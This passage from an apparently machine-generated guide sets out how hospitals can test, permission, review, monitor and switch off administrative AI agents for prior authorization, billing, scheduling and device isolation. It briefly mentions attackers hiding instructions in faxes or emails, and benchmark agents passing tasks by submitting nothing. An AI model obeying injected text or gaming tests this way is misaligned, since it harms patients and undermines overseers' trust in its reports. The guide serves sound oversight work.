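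The benchmarks also support the point about narrow jobs, since Opus's completion rate was nearly three times as high for equipment orders as for denied claims. An agent that only checks the status of claims should do even better. But a vendor can't use this defense if it markets an agent for the whole authorization process, from checking the policy to recording the approval, because that is roughly what these benchmarks test.

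The best evidence for tuning is an experiment with Qwen 3.5, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Bedi and colleagues trained it on examples of an agent following step-by-step instructions for 100 of the tasks, then tested it on the other 35. Its success rate rose from 17.1 to 40.0 percent, a statistically significant improvement. Opus 4.6 scored 25.7 percent on the same 35 tasks, but the difference between it and the trained Qwen is only five tasks and isn't statistically significant.

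The training examples and the test came from the same four simulated systems, so the model was tested on screens like those it had trained on. It might lose some of the gain when a payer redesigns its website. The model is also named after Kinetic Systems, which employs five of the 15 authors, so an independent repetition would make the result more convincing. Even if the result holds up, 40 percent is far too low for unsupervised work.

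Staff can handle the cases an agent can't only if the agent recognizes those cases and hands them over before sending a request. Suppose one product receives 100 requests, sends 90, gets 9 of those wrong and hands the other 10 to staff. Another sends 60, gets 1 wrong and hands over 40. A benchmark that counts correctly completed tasks would score the first at 81 and the second at 59. But if a wrong request takes staff two hours to fix and a handed-over one takes 20 minutes, the first product takes up about 21 hours of staff time and the second about 15. The second product's mistakes also delay treatment for fewer patients.

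Neither benchmark can settle such a comparison, because both give a single pass or fail for each task and treat harmless and harmful failures alike. HealthAdminBench can even fail an agent that reaches the right outcome, because it also checks steps along the way, such as whether the agent opened a particular tab. In other ways it is easier than real work, with no login codes, session timeouts or changes in payers' policies. Neither benchmark reports how often trained staff would pass the same tasks. Scores also depend on the grader, and the best agent's score dropped from 28.0 to 21.8 percent when Chen and colleagues had a different language model judge its work.

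### Replaying past cases

A hospital can learn more about a product by testing it on the hospital's own cases. It should set the pass marks before it sees any results, for reasons given at the end of this section. The main example below is authorization requests, and all the numbers are invented.

The hospital first replays closed cases in a copy of the records system that can't send anything out. It draws, say, 300 requests at random from recent months and restores each chart to how it looked when a clerk began work on it, so that the agent can't copy the answer from the payer's approval letter. The vendor must not have used these cases to tune the product, and the agent must run with the same model, software and settings that the hospital plans to use live.

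Experienced staff then compare the agent's request with the clerk's without knowing which is which, as in the blinded re-review of billing codes. For each case, they record whether the agent sent a correct request, sent a wrong one, handed over a case it couldn't do, or handed over one it should have finished. If the agent completes 120 requests and gets 6 wrong, its true error rate on completed requests could be from about 2 to 11 percent.

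Replaying past cases shows how the agent handles the hospital's own notes, forms and mix of payers, which no public benchmark contains. It is also the easiest way to find the kinds of case in which errors cluster. The hospital can then test any apparent cluster again on cases it set aside.

### Adding cases that must stop

A random sample of past cases is a poor test of whether the agent stops when it should. If 2 percent of requests should not go out, a sample of 300 contains only about six of them, so the hospital should create test cases in which the agent ought to stop.

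An easy way to make a test case is to copy an ordinary case and change one fact. For example, the evaluation might be seven months old, the note might belong to another patient with the same name, the scan might be for the left knee when the order is for the right, or the chart might recommend physical therapy without showing that the patient went. A nurse or an experienced clerk should confirm that the agent has to stop in each altered case. Other agents need different tests. A booking agent might be tested with a caller who mentions chest pain while changing an appointment, and security software with a suspicious computer that runs an imaging workstation.

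The agent should also attempt the unaltered originals. Otherwise, an agent that stops every time would get a perfect score. Agents in CHI-Bench apparently passed two tasks by submitting nothing. With 60 pairs, the hospital can check that the agent holds back the altered requests and completes the originals. If the agent submits none of the 60 altered requests wrongly, the hospital can rule out a wrong-submission rate above about 5 percent, by the same calculation as in the coding audit.

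To pass a stop case, the agent must withhold the request, leave the case open, record what is missing and notify someone who can act. The hospital should test the last step by checking whether the message arrives in a queue that somebody reads.

### Running each case several times

A language model can handle the same case differently on two attempts. If an agent gets a certain case wrong one time in five, a single replay has a 20 percent chance of revealing the problem, while five replays have about a two-thirds chance. The hospital has to restore the chart and the simulated payer's website before each run so the agent can't find its earlier work.

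Repeating each task also shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Opus 4.6 showed both patterns in CHI-Bench. In payer reviews, it completed 44 percent of tasks at least once and 40 percent every time, so its result on a given task rarely changed. In care management, it completed 48 percent at least once but only 4 percent every time. A hospital could exclude the types of case that an agent always fails, but this would help very little if the agent's results varied as they did in care management, because any case might fail.

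Some of the runs should put a full day's queue through the agent, because agents' success rates in CHI-Bench fell sharply when they faced 25 tasks in one session. The vendor may avoid this problem by starting a new session for each case, so the hospital should ask. Cost is rarely a good reason to skip repeat runs. CHI-Bench's best agent averaged $6.47 an attempt, and at that price running 50 cases five times costs about $1,600.

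### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the agent works on live cases as they arrive, but the hospital only records its output while staff do the work as usual. This catches problems that old cases can't show, such as a payer's redesigned form, an expired login, a test result that reaches the chart an hour after the agent looks for it, or a Monday with twice the usual volume. A four-week trial will usually cover a month-end, and a trial of a coding agent should ideally run past October 1, when the diagnosis codes change.

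The hospital should give the agent an account with no permission to submit or change anything. Telling it not to submit is a weaker safeguard, because it may not follow the instruction. As in the coding audit, staff must not see the agent's answers while they work. Reviewers should then judge every case where the agent and the staff disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

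A silent trial can't show what happens after the agent acts. If the clerk attached two notes and the agent would have attached one, the reply doesn't show how the payer would have answered the agent. The trial can test what the agent would do next at each stage of the clerk's work on a case, but only live use can test a whole exchange between the agent and a payer.

This difficulty is greater in booking, because a silent agent can't ask the caller anything. The hospital can let the agent listen to calls and record when it would have transferred them to a nurse. To test the conversation itself, staff can phone a test line and play patients, including some who are hesitant or speak little English. Security software is the easiest to test silently. It can list every device it would have isolated, and the hospital can check which were healthy and what each was doing at the time.

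### Comparing groups of patients

An agent can have an acceptable average error rate but a high error rate for some patients. Suppose it gets 40 of 1,000 requests wrong, or 4 percent. If 900 of the requests are for patients who speak English and the agent gets 27 of them wrong, its error rate for those patients is 3 percent. The other 100 requests are for patients who need an interpreter, and the agent gets 13 of them wrong, or 13 percent.

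Administrative agents may do worse for some patients for several reasons. Records from another hospital may arrive as scanned images, an agent may confuse patients whose surnames the hospital has spelled two ways, and Medicaid has its own rules. Such differences do occur in software that hospitals already use. Epic's no-show model, for example, predicted too few missed visits for Black patients in the Texas clinics.

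The hospital should compare the agent's error rates across groups defined by language, race, age, disability and type of insurance. A random sample of 300 might include only 30 patients who need an interpreter. At a 13 percent error rate, the agent would make about four mistakes in that group, too few for a reliable comparison. The hospital should therefore draw extra cases until each group has about 200. It should also compare handovers and delays. If the agent finishes most patients' requests in minutes but passes one group's requests to a queue that takes three days, that group gets slower care even though the agent makes no mistakes.

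### Setting the pass marks first

A hospital should write down the pass marks, and who can change them, before the first replay. People tend to find reasons to accept a result once they have seen it, especially after months of work and a signed contract. For example, a hospital that would have required 97 percent in January may accept 93 percent in June.

| Part of the test | Size | Example of a pass mark |
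| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 300 closed requests | Wrong submissions no more common than in the clerks' own work on the same requests |
| Stop cases | 60 altered requests and their 60 originals | No altered request sent, and at least 50 originals completed |
| Repeat runs | 50 requests, five runs each | The same correct result in all five runs for at least 45 requests |
| Silent trial | Four weeks of live requests | No error that would have cost a patient treatment, and an error rate within 1 point of the replay |
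| Patient groups | 200 requests in each group | No more than 8 wrong submissions in any group |

The pass marks should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. An agent that checks the status of claims could pass with a higher error rate than one that writes claims off, because a wrong status check is easy to redo. For ordinary mistakes, the clerks' error rate is a sensible comparison. For stop cases, the hospital may want the agent to do better than its clerks, since software can send hundreds of bad requests before anyone notices the first.

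A hospital that sets a fixed pass mark should also limit retests, because each one gives an agent below the required standard another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the hospital requires 95 correct answers out of 100. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has about a 6 percent chance of passing. If the vendor gets up to five attempts, each on 100 new cases, and its changes between attempts don't help, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to about 26 percent. Retesting on the same cases is worse, because the vendor may have fixed only the mistakes it saw. After a failure, the hospital should limit the agent to an easier group of cases or wait for a real improvement, then test it on new cases with a stricter pass mark.

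## Setting permissions, human review and monitoring

An agent that has passed its tests will still make mistakes on live work. The damage depends largely on what the hospital lets the agent do alone and how soon somebody notices the mistakes.

### Listing what each agent does

A hospital should begin with an inventory of its AI agents, because it can't limit software it doesn't know it has. Each row should describe one action, since the same billing agent may check the status of claims, which is harmless, and also write claims off, which may be final. The table shows example entries for four actions.

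| Decision and action | Account used | Who can reverse it, and how fast | Who is harmed if it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges that a denied claim can be fixed, and resubmits it | The agent's login at the payer | A biller can send a correction the same day, but the payer keeps the first version | The payer or the hospital, and the patient if the amount owed changes |
| Judges that a debt won't be paid, and sends the patient to collections | An account in the billing system | The billing manager can recall the debt within days, but can't undo the collector's calls | The patient |
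| Judges that a patient will miss a visit, and double-books the slot | An account in the scheduling system | A scheduler can move one of the patients in minutes, until shortly before the visit | Both patients, who may wait |
| Judges that a device is under attack, and isolates it | The security software's administrator account | The analyst on call can reconnect it in minutes | Anyone who depends on the device |

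Department heads will not know about every agent. Some came with an update to the records system, and others belong to contractors. A search of all the accounts that can change charts, claims or network settings will find more of them. An account that is active all night and works faster than any clerk could probably belongs to software. The hospital also has to ask its contractors directly which agents they use.

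The time to reverse an action should include the time staff take to notice the mistake. If an analyst can reconnect a pump in five minutes but ward staff need two hours to work out why it is offline, the recorded time should be two hours and five minutes. A hospital can measure this by disconnecting a spare computer from the network on a Sunday night and timing how long staff take to notice and reconnect it.

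### Choosing a degree of autonomy

In May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", according to the newsletter TinyFish. They also recommend starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy, TechInformed reports. The advice is for government, industry and critical infrastructure in general, so a hospital has to work out which of its own tasks are low-risk.

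A simple way to do this is to combine two columns of the inventory, reversibility and harm.

| | A mistake does little harm | A mistake does serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to reverse in time | Acts without routine review, or is reviewed later | Acts after approval, unless waiting is more dangerous |
| Hard to reverse in time | Acts and is reviewed later, with a cap on number and amount | Acts after approval, or only suggests |

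*Resubmitting a claim* belongs in two cells, depending on what the agent changes. If it only adds a missing policy number, it can act and be reviewed later. If it changes a diagnosis or procedure code, a coder should check that the chart supports the change before approving it. Even the simple corrections need a daily cap and frequent audits. If an agent resubmits 500 claims a day and a fault on Monday morning causes errors in a tenth of them, it will send 250 wrong claims by the end of Friday, whereas a daily audit could stop it at about 50.

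*Sending a patient to collections* should always need a person's approval. The patient may have qualified for charity care, or the insurer may still owe the money, and recalling the debt doesn't undo weeks of calls from a collector. These debts are usually months old, so there is no hurry. At five minutes each, checking 60 accounts a day takes five staff hours. The agent can safely hold a debt back from collections without approval, for example when it finds an unread application for charity care, because a mistake only delays a bill.

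*Double-booking a slot* is easy to reverse until shortly before the visit, and a mistake usually delays someone by half an hour. The software can therefore double-book on its own within fixed limits, such as two per session, and staff can review its decisions later. But it should only suggest double-bookings until the clinic has tested the no-show predictions on its own patients and checked who ends up waiting.

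*Isolating a device* is the action for which a delay can do more harm than a mistaken decision. The software should therefore isolate office computers immediately, and a person should review each isolation the same day. The software should isolate the medical devices and imaging workstations on the exclusion list only after approval from someone on duty who knows what the device is doing.

The hospital can give an agent more autonomy later, once it has its own data on the agent's error rates in live work. It should be just as ready to reduce that autonomy. If staff have moved from approving an agent's actions in advance to reviewing them afterward, they should return to advance approval if the audits lapse.

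### Putting limits in the account

A hospital can instruct an agent not to write off more than $500, or it can set the billing system to refuse any larger write-off from the agent's account. The system's refusal works whatever the language model does, but the instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else in the case. The model may misjudge whether the instruction applies or lose track of it in a long session, and an attacker can hide a contrary instruction in a fax or email that the agent reads. Agents that tried to send expired paperwork in the benchmarks might also ignore an instruction limiting write-offs.

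Each agent should have its own account. If it uses a clerk's login, staff can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the clerk changed a claim, and disabling the login locks out the clerk. The account should have only the rights the task requires, with caps on dollar amounts and on actions per hour. For riskier actions, the agent's account can prepare a claim or letter that only a person's account can release. The agent should have no right to create accounts or change permissions, since that would let it or an attacker remove the other limits. CISA's notice lists this risk as privilege escalation.

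Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads charts and sends faxes can send a chart to the wrong number, so the hospital might restrict its faxes to a list of known suppliers and payers. Software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents deny lists, which name the actions an agent may not take. A deny list blocks only what somebody thought of in advance. When an agent's job is narrow, a list of permitted actions is usually short enough to write, and the hospital can block everything else.

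An agent's access to payers' websites is harder to control because one login often lets its user do everything a clerk can, and the hospital can't change the permissions on someone else's website. The joint guidance covers agents that fill in forms and press buttons, according to the law firm Reed Smith. To limit what the agent does, the hospital can put a small program between it and the site that allows only certain pages and buttons, or leave the final click to a person.

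Permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but they don't prevent errors in permitted actions, so an agent allowed to add policy numbers can still add the wrong one. The hospital should also test the limits by attempting each forbidden action from the agent's account and checking that the system blocks it.

Common standards for agents' accounts are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a draft concept for a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST center that runs the project, the NCCoE, takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

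### What a human in the loop catches

Vendors and hospitals often answer safety concerns by saying they have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the software's work. If an agent produces 1,000 items a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes 33 staff hours, or more than four full-time employees. One full-time employee doing it alone would have less than 30 seconds per item. The log would show 1,000 human approvals with either level of staffing, just as Cigna's records showed doctors' sign-offs on claims they had rejected without opening the files.

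Even people with enough time miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

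Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That half scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, although only about 70 percent of the participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

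Biro and colleagues ran the closest test to an agent that acts after approval. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates. The study was small and simulated, but approving a drafted reply is very similar to approving a drafted appeal letter.

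Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an actual agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent that secretly made a mistake in some of them. In two tasks per person, the automatic checks didn't catch the mistake, and the researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 mistakes, or 39 percent. When they failed to fix a mistake and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. A hospital therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

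In this study, skill at the task mattered but experience with agents didn't. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. The hospital equivalent would be to have an experienced medical coder review the codes, even if someone else knows the software better.

None of these experiments tested billers, schedulers or security analysts, so the exact percentages don't apply to hospital staff. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good agent should make. This probably made reviewers perform better than they would in a hospital, because someone who finds a mistake in every third item has more reason to stay alert than someone who finds one a week. If hospital reviewers caught 39 percent of errors, and 40 of the agent's 1,000 daily items were wrong, they would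 catch about 16 errors and release 24. Each error caught would take about two hours of staff time.

### Helping reviewers find mistakes

People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and adding an explanation doesn't reliably help, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. So reviewers should see the evidence itself, such as the sentence in the chart that supports a billing code, next to the agent's answer. For the riskiest decisions, they can record their own answer before they see the agent's.

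Warnings about particular items can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The benefit may be smaller in a hospital, where errors are rarer and more of the warnings would be false alarms.

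In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after they saw the agent visibly fail, but only 1 of 11 if they completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one bad experience won't keep a reviewer careful for long. Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden mistakes in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them the results of the first half. Practice may explain some of the gain.

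Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A hospital could plant ten a week in each reviewer's queue, block them from going out, and show reviewers the ones they missed. A reviewer who catches 24 of 40 over four weeks has an estimated catch rate of 60 percent, give or take 15 points. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures, so a hospital should use the results to schedule breaks, rotation and training. Using them to punish staff will make the results less reliable.

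### What health workers say about oversight

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Many expected agents to save time on scheduling and paperwork, but also to create new work in checking and correcting what the agents did. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. Participants also expected to remain responsible for actions they hadn't taken, and wanted clear limits on what the software may do and the power to overrule it.

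Few of these workers had used an agent, so they were mostly describing what they expected. Research on a simpler tool, which drafts replies to patients, gives their expectations some support. A Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that editing AI-drafted replies can add to clinicians' work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

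Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, implementers and clinicians in the United States. They concluded that products sold as autonomous run under near-total human oversight, and one participant called current systems "0% autonomous". This seems to contradict the touchless coding described earlier, probably because the participants were mostly talking about clinical decisions. None of those listed worked in billing or security. The participants regarded prior authorization, billing and scheduling as safer places to start because mistakes there seldom threaten patients. That is true of most billing errors, but missing a caller's chest pain during booking or wrongly refusing a scan can threaten a patient.

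People in both studies described oversight as necessary, but neither study measured how many mistakes it catches. Given the experiments above, a hospital shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured that reviewer's catch rate.

### Reviewing everything, the exceptions or a sample

A hospital can check fewer items thoroughly instead of checking every item briefly. It can review exceptions (items flagged by the agent or a fixed rule) or a random sample. The invented example below uses the same 1,000 items a day, 40 of them wrong. The agent flags 100 items as uncertain, 20 of which are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 percent of errors when they spend two minutes on an item and 80 percent when they spend ten.

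| What staff review | Staff hours a day | Errors caught | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, two minutes each | 33 | 16 | Errors that look plausible at a glance |
| The 100 exceptions, ten minutes each | 17 | 16 | All 20 errors the agent was confident about |
| A random 50, ten minutes each | 8 | 1 or 2 | Nearly every individual error |

Reviewing only flagged items catches as many errors as reviewing everything and takes half the time. But nobody looks at the unflagged items, so if the agent is confident but wrong about something, reviewers won't see those errors. Flags that don't depend on the agent's confidence reduce this risk. For example, a fixed rule can flag every claim above a certain amount, every diagnosis the department has never billed before, and every case from a payer that has just changed its policy.

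The random sample prevents hardly any errors, but it lets the hospital estimate how many the agent makes. In 20 working days it covers 1,000 items with about 40 errors. Reviewers find 32 of them, which gives a measured error rate of a little over 3 percent. The sample will miss most rare, catastrophic mistakes, though. If one item in 10,000 contains such a mistake, the agent makes one every ten working days, but a sample of one item in 20 will include one only about every 200 working days, so permissions and approval have to prevent them.

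For most administrative agents, it makes sense for staff to review exceptions before they go out and a random sample of everything else afterwards. In the example, this takes 25 staff hours a day, less than reviewing everything, and the sample can also catch errors the agent made with high confidence. Actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse, such as sending patients to collections, still need individual approval.

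### What to watch after launch

Because reviewers look at items one at a time, they can miss a problem that shows only in the totals. Any change in a total has more than one possible cause, so the hospital should investigate before drawing a conclusion.

| Measure | Change to look for | If the agent is at fault | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of billed codes | More visits at the higher-paying levels | It is upcoding | Notes are more complete, or a new clinic treats sicker patients |
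| Denial rate | A rise | Its claims or requests contain errors | The payer changed a rule |
| Denial rate | A fall | It changes codes to ones that get paid, or leaves hard requests unsent | Its claims are better |
| Overturn rate (the share of appeals the hospital wins) | A rise | Its first requests leave out evidence that the appeals supply | The payer is refusing more claims wrongly |
| Overturn rate | A fall | It appeals cases it can't win | The payer is rejecting good appeals |
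| Repeat calls within a week | A rise | It ends calls without solving the problem | A billing error or a closed clinic gave patients a reason to call |
| Complaints per 1,000 contacts, by patient group | A rise in one group | It handles that group's language or insurance badly | The hospital made complaining easier for that group |
| Isolations that staff reverse | A rise | It flags healthy devices | A software update made many devices behave unusually |

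Comparing the agent's cases with similar cases handled by staff often shows whether the agent caused a change in results. If one payer's denials rise for both groups, the payer has probably changed something, but if they rise only for the agent's cases, the agent is the more likely cause. For billing codes, the hospital could compare a department that uses the agent with one that doesn't yet, then do a blinded re-review if a difference persists.

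Low numbers can be misleading too. If staff never reverse an isolation, the software may be making no mistakes, or nobody may be checking. Patients who speak little English may make few complaints because the complaint form is in English. If reviewers correct the agent less and less often, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading. The hospital can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

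The hospital needs to know how much each measure varies by chance. If it sends 2,000 claims a week and payers deny 10 percent, it should expect about 200 denials, and with only chance variation the number will fall between 173 and 227 in about 19 weeks out of 20. With 30 measures, alarms set at limits like these would produce more than one false alarm a week, and staff would soon ignore them. Wider limits, such as 160 and 240 for denials, would cut this to about four false alarms a year across all 30 measures. A slow drift can stay inside the wider limits for months, so someone should also check the trend each quarter.

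Denials also arrive weeks after the claim, so an agent that starts making errors on March 1 may not affect the denial rate until April. Some measures change the same day, such as the share of cases the agent escalates, the number of steps it takes per case, and how often a system blocks an action because the agent's account lacks permission. A sudden jump in one of these shows that something has changed, but not whether the agent is right.

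### When a payer's rules or the model changes

A payer may increase the treatment required before a knee MRI from six weeks to eight. An agent working from an old copy of the policy will keep sending requests that meet the old rule, with no drop in confidence. The hospital should name someone to read payers' notices, and every policy the agent uses should show the date when someone last checked it. After a change, that person can rerun the affected test cases and send all requests of that type to staff until the agent passes.

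A vendor may also replace the language model or edit its instructions without telling the hospital. Unlike a payer's new rule, this tends to change the agent's results for many payers at once and doesn't affect staff's work. The hospital can negotiate for notice of updates, but it should also be able to detect them. It could do this by rerunning 50 of the original test cases every week, including some where the agent must stop, in the copy of the system that can't send anything out.

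If the agent usually gets 48 of the 50 right and an update cuts its true success rate to 80 percent, it will get about 40 right, and the drop will be obvious. A fall to 92 percent would mean only two more errors, which could easily be chance. The weekly run is therefore useful for detecting large changes, but the hospital has to rely on the random sample of live work to detect small ones. The hospital should also look at which cases changed, because an agent that still gets 48 right but now sends a request it used to withhold has become more dangerous.

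When the vendor announces an update, the hospital should treat the new version as a new product. It can replay past cases again, run a short silent trial, and then give the new version 5% of the live work for a week. Every action in the log should carry the version number, so that if staff later discover a fault, they can find all the cases that version handled.

### Switching the agent off

Stopping an agent unnecessarily means some overtime for staff, but leaving a faulty one running can do far more harm, so many people should be able to stop it and only a few should be able to restart it. Every shift, including nights and weekends, needs at least one person who can stop the agent without calling the vendor or waking an executive. The hospital should write down in advance what requires a stop, such as any injury to a patient, any action outside the agent's permitted tasks, or a jump in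 a measure if nobody can explain the jump within a day.

The off switch should revoke the account's permission to act, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model following an instruction or the vendor answering a request. The hospital should keep the account's logs and, if possible, its read access, so that staff can see what the agent was doing. If the fault affects only one task, the hospital can require human approval for that task again and leave the rest running.

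Work may continue after the agent stops. Claims it has already passed to another company may still go out, patients will arrive for visits it booked, and some cases will be half finished. Staff need a list of open cases and their deadlines that they can read without the agent. The only way to know that the list works is to switch the agent off on an ordinary workday and try using it.

Staff then have to do the work by hand, and there may be too few of them. Suppose the agent handles 600 authorization requests a day and a practiced clerk can handle 30. Replacing the agent would take 20 clerks, but the hospital has kept only six. They can handle 180 requests a day, so after five days 2,100 would be waiting. The hospital should decide beforehand which requests to handle first. Urgent treatment should take priority, followed by cases close to a deadline, while routine status checks can wait.

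The six clerks may also be slower than they used to be. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which argued that people lose the skills they need to take over because the machine normally does the work. They recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. Their position paper doesn't test how much practice is enough or whether it works for billing, but practice would take little of the clerks' time. If they handled 5 percent of requests themselves, each would get five a day. Choosing those requests at random would also let the hospital keep comparing the agent with its staff.

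Practice also keeps the tools of manual work usable, because clerks who use them every day will notice when logins to payers' websites expire, phone numbers change or written procedures go out of date. If a contractor runs the agent, the hospital needs to know whether anyone at the contractor still does the work by hand, and who.

Staff should report incidents involving agents through the reporting system they already use for other mistakes, with a checkbox to show that software took the action. A separate system for AI would miss reports from people who don't know an agent was involved. Reports of patient harm then go to the patient safety team, wrong claims to the compliance office, wrongly opened records to the privacy officer, and signs of an intruder to the security team. The person responsible for the agent should get a copy of every report, including near misses, and pass the technical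 details to the vendor without unnecessary patient data.

Each report should record the agent's version, the account, what the agent did, who noticed the mistake and how long it took to reverse. Someone then has to search for the same mistake elsewhere, because an agent that misreads a form is more likely than a clerk to have repeated the error on every similar claim since the last update.

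## Who answers for the agent's decisions: law, contracts and outside checks

Nobody can sue or fine an agent, so when one sends a false claim or opens the wrong patient's record, regulators and courts turn to the hospital that used it and sometimes to the vendor that supplied it. Most American rules written for medical AI don't cover administrative software, but older laws on false claims, discrimination and privacy still apply, whether a clerk or a program did the work.

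### American rules for clinical AI

Congress took most administrative software out of medical device regulation in December 2016. The provision, now section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, excludes software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility", and its examples include billing information and appointment schedules (quoted in Shapiro and Newberger, 2017, *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone*). Under this exclusion, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels such software "likely not a device" in *Step 2* of its online guide for developers, so a vendor can sell a coding or booking agent without showing the FDA that it works.

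The exclusion applies to each function of a product separately. If a booking agent also judges whether a caller's chest pain needs an ambulance, that function may count as a medical device. An agent that transfers every caller who mentions a symptom is more likely to count as administrative.

Federal civil rights rules make a similar distinction. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. One regulation under it, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools", which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes as any tools, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. The regulation requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use variables such as race or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination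 from them.

Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, writes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that this regulation doesn't apply to tools for administration, billing or patient scheduling. Coding is part of billing, so coding agents almost certainly fall outside it, as do no-show models. Authorization agents are harder to classify, because the firm counts tools that analyze medical necessity among those that affect care. If an agent decides that a patient's notes don't justify a scan and never sends the request, the patient loses the scan just as she would if a clinical tool had advised against it. A hospital would therefore be wise to treat that agent as covered.

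In October 2025 a federal court struck down some provisions of the 2024 rule that contains section 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) says the others remain in force.

California's AB 3030 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has reviewed are exempt. The California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial intelligence in health care services* (2024) excludes appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters from "patient clinical information". A text giving the time of a knee scan therefore needs no notice, but an unreviewed text explaining the result does. State licensing authorities enforce the law against hospitals and clinics, and the state medical board enforces it against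 physicians.

### How the European Union classifies the same jobs

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and record-keeping. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include some administrative tasks. The most detailed interpretation of Annex III so far is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The table applies these guidelines to tasks that hospitals and payers give to software. Where the Commission gives no matching example, the classification is inferred from its definitions.

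| Job | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking medical appointments | No | The Commission gives this as an example |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes | The Commission gives this as an example |
| Detecting anger in a caller's voice and transferring the call | Yes | The Commission gives a call center example; this is emotion recognition |
| Deciding whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded care | Yes, if a public authority uses it or someone uses it for one | It controls access to an essential service |
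| Checking a company's claim for reimbursement | No, under the rule on public benefits | The claim doesn't come from an individual |
| Predicting whether a patient will pay a bill | Possibly | Judging creditworthiness includes a person's "ability and willingness" to pay for services |
| Isolating computers under attack | No | It serves only cybersecurity, and hospital care isn't among the listed kinds of infrastructure |
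| Scoring how well staff review an agent's work | Probably | It evaluates employees' performance |

American hospitals treat "propensity to pay" as a routine billing score, but in Europe the same score could bring the duties of a high-risk system if it affects whether a patient gets care or credit. A phone agent that only books visits is not on the high-risk list, but adding software that detects anger in callers' voices would put it there. Detecting pain would not count as emotion recognition, because the Commission treats pain as a physical state.

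The Commission classes chatbots that trigger emergency medical services in medical institutions as high-risk. A vendor might therefore leave the symptom check out of a booking agent to avoid the extra duties that classification brings, even though this would make the agent more dangerous.

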